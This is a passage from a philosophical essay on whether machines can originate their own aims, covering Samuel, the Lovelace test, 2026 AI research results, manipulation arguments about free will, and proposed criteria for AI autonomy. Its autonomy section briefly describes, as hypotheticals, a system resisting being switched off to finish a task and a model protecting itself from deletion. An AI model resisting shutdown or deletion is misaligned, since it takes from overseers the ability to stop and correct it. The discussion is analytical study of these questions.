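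Samuel replied in September, in the same journal. A machine is not a genie and has no will, he wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by the programmer's rules. Samuel accepted that a program might change the rules by which it derives its intentions, or change how it changes them, or even design a better machine. But it could do none of this until someone had told it how, so he concluded that a machine carrying out human wishes could never develop a will of its own.

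Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than their articles suggest. Wiener assumed that the purpose comes from us, since he feared machines that would pursue a badly chosen human purpose too effectively. Samuel's own program shows that "put in" is ambiguous. He put in the procedure for finding the weights, but the program found the weights and used them to beat him.

Samuel's argument about the will is harder to assess because it would also apply to people if heredity and upbringing gave them all their ways of learning. He saw this, and said that anyone who rejected his conclusion must believe either in magic or that human actions are as mechanical as the machine's. He refused to believe that his reply and Wiener's article were both mechanically determined, but he gave no reason why they could not be, whereas Clarke had at least appealed to our experience of acting. Philosophers including Paul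 Ziff and Hilary Putnam were debating programmed robots in the same years, but they mostly asked whether a robot could have feelings.

Samuel also made a seldom-mentioned exception for machines made of artificial nerve cells. He thought such machines might one day exist, and that their behaviour would be unpredictable and possibly dangerous because nobody would know their internal connections. The largest ones possible at the time were closer to a flatworm than to a human brain, but he wrote that if they became practical, people would have to examine the question much more closely than he or Wiener had. Today's language models are machines of this kind. Their makers choose the training text and procedure, but training then sets billions of weights that no person chose individually.

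### The Lovelace Test

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's remark into a test. They were dissatisfied with Turing's proposal that a machine should pass for human in conversation, because it rewards programmers for tricks. On their definition, a machine with a human designer passes if:

1. it produces some output;
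2. the output is not a fluke of the hardware, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it;
3. the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

The third condition is meant to rule out programs like Bringsjord and Ferrucci's own story writer, BRUTUS. Its stories may impress a reader, but its designers know where the themes and phrases came from because they put them there.

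A test that a machine passes when its designer can't explain its output measures the designer's ignorance. A program with a repeatable mistake may pass for a week, then fail once its author finds the mistake, though the program hasn't changed. The result also depends on what counts as an explanation. The engineers who build a language model can describe every multiplication that leads to a given sentence, but usually can't say why those multiplications produce that sentence and not another. If describing the multiplications is enough, no such model could ever pass, but if the engineers must also say why they produce that sentence, such models pass routinely.

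The test would give odd results for people too. If a neurologist fully explained how a poet came to write a line, we would not conclude that the poet had stopped being its source. An explanation takes credit away from BRUTUS because it shows that other people had already done the important work. It would be better to look directly for that earlier work, and for anyone steering the machine while it runs. Two cases from 2026 make this possible to different degrees.

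### Open problems under a fixed budget

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, counted 652 as unsolved in August 2026. AI systems had already solved several, but the most impressive results came from AI companies that had disclosed little about how they got them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an attempt to solve such problems openly. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he thought important and difficult. The task was to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

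Five models made one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but no internet access or human help. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

The first solution was a disproof. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and it is bipartite if its points can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that a graph could be very close to bipartite in all its finite parts and still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that if the finite parts are close enough, three colours always suffice. This solution cost $218 and took 15 hours. The second, which cost $247, proved a conjecture about how many different primes must divide the sums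 of pairs of numbers from a set.

Nobody directed Astra as it worked, because the setup excluded a human adviser. It can't have copied a known proof either, since none existed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom are more careful about how new the ideas are. Solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Experts may therefore need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one, and the proofs' originality is much less certain than their correctness.

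Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets. Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once, though this took more than $220,000 of computing. It disproved the colouring conjecture in all six attempts, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. Astra therefore does not simply have one stored route to the answer, although every attempt started from the same problem statement.

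Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Those later solutions add to the evidence that AI systems can produce new mathematics, but Epoch AI's own runs are better evidence about where the work came from, because Epoch AI published the budget, the tools and the failures.

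### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. It said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had done this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence system built around repeated stretches of DNA, into a tool for editing genes.

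*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents were directed by a single research brief. The brief was to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, opening new tasks as they went, while other agents reviewed the work. They sorted through about 200,000 groups of these enzymes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

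The discovery came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. Human scientists then found in the laboratory that the cell transcribes the repeats into a set of short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

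A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described the same system. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" and denied that the two groups had merely studied related proteins, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

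If Mestre is right about the content, he had the result first, but that does not show that Claude got it from him. His conversations would have had to enter the model's training or reach the agents some other way during the search. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports Anthropic's statement that it did not train the model on users' transcripts, and adds that no one has established that his work was used. Two groups searching the DNA of the same viruses could also find the same repeats independently. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had separately described a comparable but distinct system, which makes a coincidence a little easier to believe.

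Both Mestre and Anthropic stand to gain from credit for the discovery, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. An independent audit of that data would help, as would repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre began sharing his results. If that model also found the repeats, his conversations would not be needed to explain the discovery. For now, the enzyme case is weaker evidence of a new result than the Erdős proofs are, even though the agents had more freedom to choose what to investigate.

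### A new result and a self-originated aim

Even if Claude's agents owed nothing to Mestre, and so made a discovery of their own in the sense people usually argue about, they were looking for new enzyme systems because Anthropic's team had asked for them. The aim was narrower still in the Erdős runs, where each model received the exact statement it had to prove or disprove. Adamczewski and Bloom say their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, "not to find them".

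The agents did set themselves smaller aims. To disprove the colouring conjecture, Astra had to construct a sequence of graphs, each with fewer lines than the last, and nobody told it to. In the enzyme search, an agent likewise decided that some repeats were worth counting. Samuel called such aims subsidiary intentions, but he underestimated how much of the difficulty of research they would include. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas, the intermediate results in a proof, is often much harder than proving them. As Samuel predicted, though, the smaller aims were useful because of the aim the agents already had.

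Evidence that a machine produced a new result therefore doesn't establish that it had a new aim. One can check whether a result is new by searching the earlier literature. To check whether an aim is new, one would have to know whether the machine would have pursued it without the brief, and whether it was only a step towards something somebody had asked for. Departing from instructions isn't enough, since a faulty program does that too. Experimenters have started to study what language models do when nobody gives them a task, which bears more directly on the question than any proof or discovery that somebody requested.

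Turing's reply about teaching still has some force here, because human aims also have histories. One of the conjectures that Astra disproved in the extra attempts dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". His parents were both mathematics teachers, so his interest in such questions may well have begun with them. But an upbringing that leads someone to ask questions is different from a request to answer a particular one. Epoch AI gave Astra the conjecture itself, along with a budget and a deadline.

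## Thought experiments about controlled and designed agents

A philosopher who invents an agent can decide what went into it, then change one thing while keeping the rest the same. Real agents are harder to study this way because nobody can list everything that led Erdős to care about numbers, or everything that a language model took from its training. Since the 1960s, philosophers have invented such agents mostly to ask whether people can be responsible for acts that earlier causes made inevitable. In these thought experiments, another mind either steers the agent as it acts or arranged long beforehand what it would do.

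### Steering an agent while it acts

In 1963 Richard Taylor imagined that a physiologist had wired him to an instrument with buttons. One button makes him will to raise his hand, and the hand goes up. Another makes him will to squeeze the trigger of a rifle that the physiologist has aimed at a passer-by. Nothing obstructs these movements, and each follows from Taylor's own act of will. Taylor nevertheless concludes, in a passage McKenna quotes in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, that this is "the perfect description of a puppet".

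Taylor's example works well against the view he was attacking, that people are free whenever they do what they will to do and nothing stops them. But the buttons also disconnect the controlled man's act of will from the rest of his mind, since he may like the passer-by and have no reason to shoot. The missing connection with his other wishes could be what makes him a puppet, whoever presses the buttons.

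Christopher Peacocke's *Sense and Content* (1983) describes a puppet with a human-looking body, controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The computer stores an enormous but finite list of conditionals, each stating what a typical human would do after a particular history of stimulation. The body therefore behaves as a person would in any situation. Peacocke denies that it has beliefs or desires, because the process that produces its behaviour is of the wrong kind.

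The distance to Mars doesn't matter here. In Daniel Dennett's story *Where Am I?* (1978), surgeons move Dennett's brain to a vat, where it goes on controlling his body by radio, and few readers would conclude that his movements are no longer his. Putting the Martian computer inside the body's skull wouldn't help either, since it would still only look up answers that whoever compiled the list had thought out in advance. Unless a Martian is choosing the responses as they are sent, the body is closer to a case of outside design than it first appears.

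In the first of the four cases in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom describes an agent who has a mind but is continuously controlled. Neuroscientists have created Professor Plum and can manipulate him with radio-like technology. They produce each of his states from moment to moment, and so take him through reasoning that leads him to kill Ms White for selfish reasons.

Pereboom's Plum meets the conditions that four leading theories set for free action. No irresistible desire drives him, and he acts in character. He wants to have the desires he acts on. He responds to reasons in a stable and sane way, and he can generally adjust his conduct to moral reasons. So Plum's decision, unlike the one in Taylor's example, fits with the rest of his mind.

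Several philosophers doubt that anyone could meet these conditions while other people produced his every state. One is Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, whom McKenna lists among the critics who think the scientists bypass Plum's agency altogether. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, compares such control with causal deviance. In Donald Davidson's standard example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His wish causes the man's fall, but he does not let go intentionally. Buckareff thinks the scientists' activity likewise changes the process that leads to the killing, so that the process no longer counts as Plum's exercise of agency.

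McKenna replies that, on a more charitable reading, Plum's thinking might consist of the scientists' interventions, much as other people's thinking consists of neurons firing. This reading makes the case coherent but makes it harder to see what the scientists take away from Plum.

In Pereboom's later version, a neuroscientist presses a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes Plum reason more selfishly. Pereboom made this change in response to Demetriou, but Matheson (2015) says in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* that it considerably weakened the argument and was unnecessary. The new version avoids the worry about agency, because most of the reasoning is now Plum's. But a bad night's sleep can also make someone more selfish, and people do not usually excuse a murder for that reason.

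### Designing an agent beforehand

Pereboom's other cases gradually remove the control. In the second, the neuroscientists cannot control Plum directly, but they programmed him at the start to weigh reasons in an often selfish way, and this leads him to kill Ms White. In the third, he is an ordinary human being whose family and community rigorously trained him to be just as selfish when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true, meaning that the remote past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens afterwards.

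Pereboom argues that no step from one case to the next changes whether Plum is responsible, so if he is not responsible in the first case, he is not responsible in the fourth. The second case only adds a delay between the scientists' work and the killing. The third replaces strange causes with familiar ones, and in the fourth such causes operate everywhere, not just in Plum's childhood.

In the first of these steps, Plum goes from being directed from outside to being designed from outside. Brougham had made a similar move when he said it did not matter whether God directs the wasp continually or gave it the knowledge beforehand. Anyone who rejects the step has to explain why a delay between the outside influence and the action would matter.

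Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) describes an agent who is designed before he exists. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the state of the world to work out which atoms to combine to make a zygote, a fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary. The zygote will develop into a man, Ernie, who in thirty years will deliberate rationally, judge a certain action best and perform it, bringing about the event. Ernie has excellent self-control, and Diana does not intervene again after creating the zygote.

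In an earlier thought experiment, Mele described a philosopher called Beth, whose dean envies the productivity of her colleague Ann. The dean has brainwashers give Beth Ann's values overnight. Afterwards the two work equally hard and care equally about their work, but Ann developed her values over many years, whereas the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to judge and revise hers. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on an agent's history can therefore excuse Beth and not Ann. Ernie is harder to excuse on these grounds, because he had no earlier values for Diana to override and acquired his values as he grew up.

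### The manipulation argument

Arguments from such cases share a form, which McKenna sets out roughly as follows:

1. An agent whom someone has manipulated into an act does not act freely and is not responsible for it, even if he meets every condition that compatibilists propose.
2. No relevant difference separates this agent from a normal person who meets the same conditions in a deterministic world.
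3. So a normal person in a deterministic world does not act freely either, and is not responsible.

Compatibilists, who think people could act freely and responsibly even if determinism were true, have to reject one of the first two premises. In McKenna's terms, those who reject the first give a hard-line reply, and those who reject the second by finding a relevant difference give a soft-line reply.

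Soft-line replies seem easier to accept, since they let us keep thinking that Plum, the neuroscientists' victim, is innocent. But McKenna thinks they usually only postpone the problem. If a compatibilist says that Plum lacks some capacity or kind of history, Pereboom can add it to the story. A compatibilist could stop this only by showing that nobody could ever deliberately reproduce the causes of a normal free act, and McKenna sees no good reason to believe that.

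McKenna therefore begins with Plum in the fourth case, who can feel remorse or pride, resents slights, and developed morally as other people do. At this stage neither side may assume that determinism rules out Plum's responsibility, since that is what they are arguing about. If Pereboom is right that no step between the cases makes a difference, then whether Plum is responsible must also remain an open question in the other cases, including the first. McKenna concludes only that it is not clear that the manipulated Plum isn't responsible, which is enough to prevent anyone from treating the first premise as established.

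Pereboom replied in 2008 that someone undecided about the fourth case should still be willing to learn from a clearer one, and that the first case is clearer. This is a reasonable way to treat unclear cases, but it supports Pereboom's conclusion only for people who are more confident that the controlled Plum is innocent than that ordinary people are responsible. Someone who is more confident about ordinary people can use the same method to reach McKenna's conclusion.

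Fischer (2011), in *The Zygote Argument Remixed*, also starts with ordinary people, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie in the usual way. Fischer says that even if they had very specific intentions about what Ernie would do thirty years later, those intentions would be irrelevant to whether he is responsible for doing it. Diana, unlike the parents, can reliably carry out her plan. This gives her much more power over the future, but Ernie could make up his mind in the same way in both cases.

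Kristin Mickelson, who formerly published as Demetriou, questions the last step of the argument. Mickelson argues that even if Ernie is not responsible, determinism may not be the reason. The reason may instead be that he did not create himself and that his zygote's make-up was a matter of luck for him, which would also be true in a world without deterministic laws. If so, the zygote story counts against everyone's freedom, whether or not determinism is true, because nobody chose the zygote they came from.

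### Robots and their programmers

In *The Feelings of Robots* (1959), Paul Ziff argued that robots cannot have feelings, for two reasons. First, only a living thing can literally be said to feel tired, and a robot is a mechanism and not alive. Second, a robot does whatever its maker programs it to do. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (Long, 2010) quotes Ziff's remark that its behaviour "will depend on the whim of the man who makes it". An engineer could make a robot that acted tired after lifting a feather, or cried out when someone caressed it. Ziff concluded that the only psychological truths in such cases are about the makers.

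This resembles Lovelace's objection, but Ziff attributes the robot's apparent feelings and purposes to its maker, whereas Lovelace attributed the engine's methods to its maker. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, notes that Ziff's argument does not depend on the technology of his time, so better robots alone would not refute it.

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, discusses the argument that a robot only plays behaviour as a phonograph record plays music, so anyone who laughs at its joke is enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam accepts this for a robot that contains only a library of routines that a programmer imagined in full detail. But a programmer could build a robot that starts out as helpless as a baby, grows up among people and learns their culture. If such a robot invented a joke, the programmer would have invented only "a system which could one day produce new jokes".

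Peacocke's later example complicates this reply. His computer is also a library, but the entries in its list depend on the body's whole past. The body would tell different jokes after different upbringings, as a learner would. Even an observer who watched it for years could not tell from its behaviour whether it had learned anything. Putnam's distinction between a library and a learner is sound, but applying it requires looking inside the machine.

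The second argument is that a robot has no character of its own, because someone could reprogram it at any time to behave in the opposite way. Putnam answers that surgeons might do the same to a criminal and turn him into a good citizen. If he could still learn and change, perhaps even back into a criminal, the surgeons would not have made him a monster. Putnam assumes that his robot obeys the same psychological laws as people do, so an engineer can reprogram it only as far as a surgeon can reprogram a human being.

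Putnam responds similarly to the philosopher Kurt Baier, who had argued that a programmer could make a robot treat its formerly pleasant states as painful. Putnam says that whether this is possible depends on what those states are. If a state is peripheral, like a signal from a limb, a surgeon could reconnect it in a person too. If it is a highly organised state of the whole brain, such a swap may be impossible even in a robot. We can easily imagine Ziff's robot that tires after lifting a feather because we imagine a simple robot.

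Putnam also found a defect that the two arguments share. Both rely on a robot being an artefact whose designer settled its behaviour in advance. But we might discover that we are artefacts ourselves, and that superintelligent creators anticipated our every remark. If the arguments were sound, that discovery would prove that we had never been conscious. Forty years later, Mele described the same situation in his case of Ernie, but used it to raise a question about responsibility rather than consciousness.

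Putnam thought that the question of whether his robot was conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", the decision being whether to accept robots as members of our linguistic community. Long objects that an animal's behaviour gets its meaning from the animal's needs and interests, which a robot lacks. A welding robot may repeatedly fail to weld a joint that is out of position, but if anyone's intentions are frustrated, they are those of the people running the production line. Long is right about the welder, but it is harder to say whether any machine could have interests of its own, and Long's insistence that only living things can have them comes close to assuming the answer.

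### Who would correct the movement

Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) distinguishes what a creature does from what merely happens to it by what is going on while the creature moves, not by what caused the movement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs. Frankfurt contrasts it with a spider to which the same movements merely happen, because a boy has tied strings to its legs.

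Frankfurt calls this kind of control "guidance". Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes his definition of purposive behaviour. Behaviour is purposive when it is subject to adjustments that compensate for whatever would throw it off course, and when whatever explains the disturbance does not also explain the adjustment, so that the correction comes from an independent mechanism. A person guides the behaviour when the activity of that mechanism counts as the person's own. Otherwise the behaviour may be purposive without anyone guiding it, as when our pupils widen in the dark.

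An agent can guide a movement without ever correcting it. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may like its speed and direction and never touch the wheel. Frankfurt says he is still guiding the car because he is prepared and able to intervene. Di Nucci uses this idea to explain cases such as Davidson's climber, who has the wish that would make sense of letting go but has no control over his hand.

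Frankfurt used the spider against Davidson's view that actions are movements with intentions or reasons behind them, since he thought a spider could act without having any. Stephen Butterfill, in the lecture course *Mind and Reality*, asks whether we are sure that spiders have no intentions, and recommends research on spider cognition. Some jumping spiders plan detours to reach their prey. But Frankfurt needs only some animal that moves itself without intentions, and that animal could be simpler than a jumping spider.

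On Frankfurt's account, it matters whether another mind directs Plum now or designed him earlier. Suppose a loud noise distracts Plum as he reaches for the gun. In the first case, the neuroscientists would have to produce the states that bring him back to his purpose, so they are guiding him, as the boy guides the spider. In the second, Plum would recover on his own. Frankfurt had already made this distinction in a 1975 essay about a devil or neurologist with power over someone else's mind. If the manipulator keeps intervening, as with a marionette, the subject is not really a person, but if he gives the subject a stable character and then leaves it alone, the subject may be morally responsible for what follows.

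The coasting driver example creates a difficulty. In Frankfurt's most famous example, from 1969, a man called Black wants Jones to shoot Smith and is ready to manipulate Jones if he hesitates. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt thinks Jones is responsible, and most readers agree. But Black, like the driver, was ready and able to intervene, so by that standard he was also guiding the shooting. We could accept that two agents can guide one act, but then showing that a creature guides its own movement would not rule out someone else guiding it too.

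### What set up the response

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) returns to causes but distinguishes two kinds. A triggering cause sets off a behaviour at a particular moment. A structuring cause explains why that trigger produces this behaviour rather than another. When a room gets cold, a metal strip in the thermostat bends, closes a circuit and starts the furnace. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the electrician wiring the strip to the furnace, when he could have wired it to the garage door.

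In general terms, an internal state *C* produces a movement *M*, and *C* normally occurs when a condition *F* holds in the surroundings. In the thermostat, *C* is the bent strip, *M* is starting the furnace, and *F* is the cold. Dretske asks whether *C* came to produce *M* because *C* indicates *F*, and if so, to whom that fact mattered.

Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. The rat is in an internal state *C* whenever it sees the light. At first *C* has no connection with pressing, but after the rat has happened to press with the light on and got food enough times, *C* makes it press. The light is now the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the rat's history, in particular the fact that *C* occurred when the light was on, which was when pressing produced food. If *C* had occurred at random, the connection would not have formed.

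The thermostat's strip also indicates the temperature, which helps explain why the strip controls the furnace. But this is only because the electrician knew that the strip indicates the temperature and wanted a warm house, so the reasons are the electrician's.

A moth that instinctively dives when it hears a bat has an internal state that indicates bats. Natural selection connected that state to diving because similar states indicated bats to the moth's ancestors, so this moth would have the connection even if its own state had never indicated a bat. Dretske counts the dive as the moth's behaviour because its cause is inside the moth. But he thinks a creature acts for its own reasons only when what its internal states indicated to it, rather than to its ancestors, explains why it responds as it does, and that requires learning.

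Guidance separates the thermostat from the rat less sharply, because both correct for disturbances. The thermostat keeps the furnace running longer if someone opens a window, and the rat can press the lever with its other paw if someone holds one down. Frankfurt has to add that the rat's correcting mechanism counts as the rat, while the thermostat's doesn't count as any agent, and his definition gives no way to tell which mechanisms count. One possible difference is that the rat's pressing depends on its other needs, since it will leave the lever when it is full or smells a cat, whereas the thermostat has only one task.

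| Case | What would correct the movement | What set up the response |
|---|---|---|
| Spider walking | The spider | Evolution |
| Spider on strings | The boy | The boy, step by step |
| Thermostat | Its own mechanism | The electrician |
| Rat that has learned to press a lever | The rat | Its own experience, in a cage that an experimenter arranged |
| Plum under continuous control | The neuroscientists | The neuroscientists |
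| Plum programmed at the start | Plum | The neuroscientists |
| Mele's Ernie | Ernie | His own experience, which Diana foresaw |

The two accounts disagree about the walking spider and the programmed Plum because both agents guide their own movements, but neither learned to respond as it does, unless we follow McKenna and give Plum a normal history after the programming. Dretske's learning requirement seems too strict for the spider if the question is only whether it moves itself. It is more plausible as an account of whose reasons lie behind the movement. Even then, it oddly implies that an exact copy of the trained rat, created by accident, would have no reasons of its own until it had learned something, although it would press the lever and correct itself just as well as the original.

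The rat's experimenter also poses a difficulty, because he decided which lever presses would be rewarded and so used the rat's learning to get the behaviour he wanted. Dretske can reply that the experimenter could do this only by giving the rat evidence, whereas the electrician just joined two wires. That is a real difference in method, but it does not remove outside design, since Ernie learns everything for himself and still does what Diana planned.

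### What intuitions about these cases can prove

The first premise of the manipulation argument rests mainly on readers' sense that Plum or Ernie is not to blame. Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw investigated one influence on such judgements in *Manipulating Morality* (2015). Participants read about someone who does wrong in a situation that another person has brought about. They blamed the wrongdoer less when the other person had intended the wrong act than when he had not.

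This happened only when the act matched the intention exactly. A further study traced the effect to the participants' impression that the other person was controlling the wrongdoer. Phillips and Shaw also tested whether people had a fixed amount of blame to share out, and whether the wrongdoer's situation seemed harder to resist. Neither of these simpler explanations accounted for the results.

These findings make it risky to carry the verdict on Plum from Pereboom's first case to his fourth, where nobody intended the killing except Plum. Part of the reluctance to blame him may come from the neuroscientists' plan, which has no counterpart in ordinary determinism. But the participants read about people under pressure from their circumstances, so applying the results to professors under radio control or men designed by a goddess requires a further inference. Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo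 reported in 2017 that attributions of responsibility fell most when the manipulation bypassed the agent's own mental states. If that holds for Plum, readers may hesitate to blame him because they suspect that his reasoning is a sham, as Demetriou and Buckareff argue.

Pereboom had anticipated the point about intentions. He suggested replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance and that nobody designed, and thought Plum would still not be responsible. This is the right comparison, but readers who have just considered the neuroscientists may carry their verdict over to the machine. An experimenter could check this by giving the machine version to people who have not read the original.

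Even a perfectly reliable result would only show how people judge. If almost everyone who understands Taylor's wired man denies that he is free, that is good evidence that the theory Taylor was attacking omits part of what we mean by "free". Such agreement is much weaker evidence about whether Diana's intention really excuses Ernie, because people can all give weight to something that doesn't deserve it. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), also by Fischer, proposes an explanation of this kind for why the zygote argument attracts people even though it fails.

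Suppose lightning had put the same atoms together in Mary instead of Diana doing it. Ernie would have had the same childhood and thoughts, and done the same deed for the same reasons. Someone who blames this Ernie but excuses the Ernie Diana created has to say that responsibility can depend on an event thirty years earlier that made no difference to anything in him.

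## Criteria and measures of self-determination in artificial systems

Mele could stipulate everything that went into Ernie, but people who build, sell or regulate AI agents have to judge systems whose history they only partly know. They have proposed many criteria, which often conflict. In *Autonomy: What is it?*, her introduction to a collection of papers, Boden (2008) warned that the contributors' attempts to clarify "autonomy" might not even be consistent with one another. The warning still applies, partly because different criteria test for different kinds of outside source.

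### Where the goals come from

One common criterion is that a system's goals must arise in the system itself, and today's AI mostly fails to meet it. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, observe that people set the goals of systems that learn by trial and error, and that users supply the starting goals of systems built on language models. A system of the second kind can divide the job of managing a meeting into smaller tasks, such as inviting people, drawing up the agenda and writing the summary, but these are what Samuel called subsidiary intentions.

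*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) discusses instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach the goal it was given. For instance, a system told to finish a job might try to stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. Its maker may neither foresee nor want this, so the goal is not simply the maker's. But the system has this goal only because of the job, and would presumably drop it if being switched off no longer kept the job from being finished.

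"Arise in" is hard to define. If a program picked its goal at random from a list of a thousand, nobody else would have chosen that goal, but it would be no more the program's own than a winning number is the lottery machine's. If the goal has to follow from what the system already values, we can ask whether those values arose in the system, and so on back to its training.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that a digital agent develops freely if the changes to it come from within, serve its own higher-order goals, and fit a stable core of preferences and reasoning abilities. She does not require the agent to have made that core. This is sensible, since no human being could meet such a requirement, but it means that Ernie, whose core Diana planned, also qualifies. Sekatskaya accepts that compatibilists still have to explain how manipulation differs from ordinary causes.

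### Who has authority over the goals

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) calls an agent autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, regardless of where its goals came from. A mandate is an authorisation that sets out what the agent may do on someone's behalf, and that this person can revoke. An agent with a mandate is delegated. A coding agent that finishes a task for a developer is therefore delegated, while a game-playing agent that trains against itself is autonomous, even though its programmer gave it the aim of winning.

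Ferreira applies his rule only to systems that already count as agents, which must have, at least in part, perception, intentions, a way to weigh what matters, constraints and feedback. A wound-up clock therefore does not become autonomous just because nobody gives it a mandate.

His criterion has two advantages. It treats people and machines alike, since parents and teachers shape our goals but lose their authority over us when we grow up. It is also fairly easy to apply, because contracts and account settings usually show who can give an agent orders, whereas nobody can trace all the sources of its goals.

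The problem with Ferreira's rule is that a mandate depends on what other people permit. If a customer revokes an assistant's mandate but the company that runs it keeps the assistant running, the assistant becomes autonomous under the rule at that moment, though nothing in it has changed. The rule also requires little of an agent, since the self-training game player meets it even though, like Samuel's checkers program, it cannot give up the aim of winning.

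Ferreira adds that every agent, including an autonomous one, should have an identifiable owner who can shut it down. He distinguishes this power, which determines whether the agent keeps running, from a mandate, which determines what it is entitled to do. The distinction is useful for deciding who should answer for an agent's behaviour. It is less convincing as an account of independence, because an owner who shuts down any agent whose goals displease him controls which goals agents pursue without giving orders. If the owner never uses this power, the agent's acts might still be its own, like Jones's in Frankfurt's example, but we cannot tell from the absence of a mandate whether he has used it.

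### Whether the system maintains itself

Enactivists, who ground agency in the way living bodies organise themselves, set a much higher standard. Fourie lists three conditions from their work:

- **Individuality:** the system makes itself distinct from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line.
- **Normativity:** what counts as good or bad for the system follows from what it needs to go on existing.
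- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system actively regulates its dealings with its surroundings.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, dies without food, and drives its own swimming. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) applies these conditions to current language models and concludes that they are not agents. People power and repair the computers a model runs on, and a bad answer does the model no damage within a conversation.

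This criterion explains why a goal belongs to a creature. The dog's thirst is the dog's own because the dog will die if it never drinks. A language model that books a restaurant has nothing comparable at stake.

However, many acts do nothing for the survival of whoever performs them. Brougham's wasp works to provision a larva she will never see. A patient on a ventilator depends on other people and machines to stay alive, but she still decides for herself what to tell her doctors. Enactivists can reply, correctly, that both have living bodies that maintain themselves in other ways. But then an act need not serve a creature's survival to be its own, and we need another reason to think that only living things can originate acts.

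Much of the disagreement about AI comes from how people read the normativity condition. Wissuchek and Zschech start from the same three conditions and a looser set that requires interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. They judge that systems built on large models come closer to meeting the combined list than earlier kinds of AI. This judgement depends on their reading of normativity, which requires only that goals guide the system's behaviour, whoever set them. Barandiaran and Almendros can accept that a language model's behaviour fits a goal. The two sides disagree about whether the goal must also come from the system's own needs.

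Sekatskaya also includes self-preservation among her criteria, but in a weaker sense. She asks only that a system track and protect its own operation because its goals depend on it, and thinks current models do this to some degree. Enactivists hold that the goals themselves must arise from the system's need to survive. A model that protects itself from deletion could therefore meet her condition but not theirs.

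### Whether it starts unasked

Sekatskaya also requires an agent to be able to start acting by itself. She says most publicly available language models can't because their makers built them to wait for a request and answer it, but she sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't. Every animal that can plan can also start acting by itself, because its ancestors had to look for food long before any of them could reason. Language models developed in a different order, so a model can reason well about a problem and still do nothing until somebody writes to it.

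Ferreira gives a similar description of most AI agents. They carry out their long series of steps only after a request, an event, a schedule or a tool result triggers them. He thinks a useful assistant also has to judge whether to act at all. In his example, an assistant receives a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The individual signals do not determine which one the assistant should raise first. It should start with the workplace warning, unless the school messages say that the user's child is on the way to hospital.

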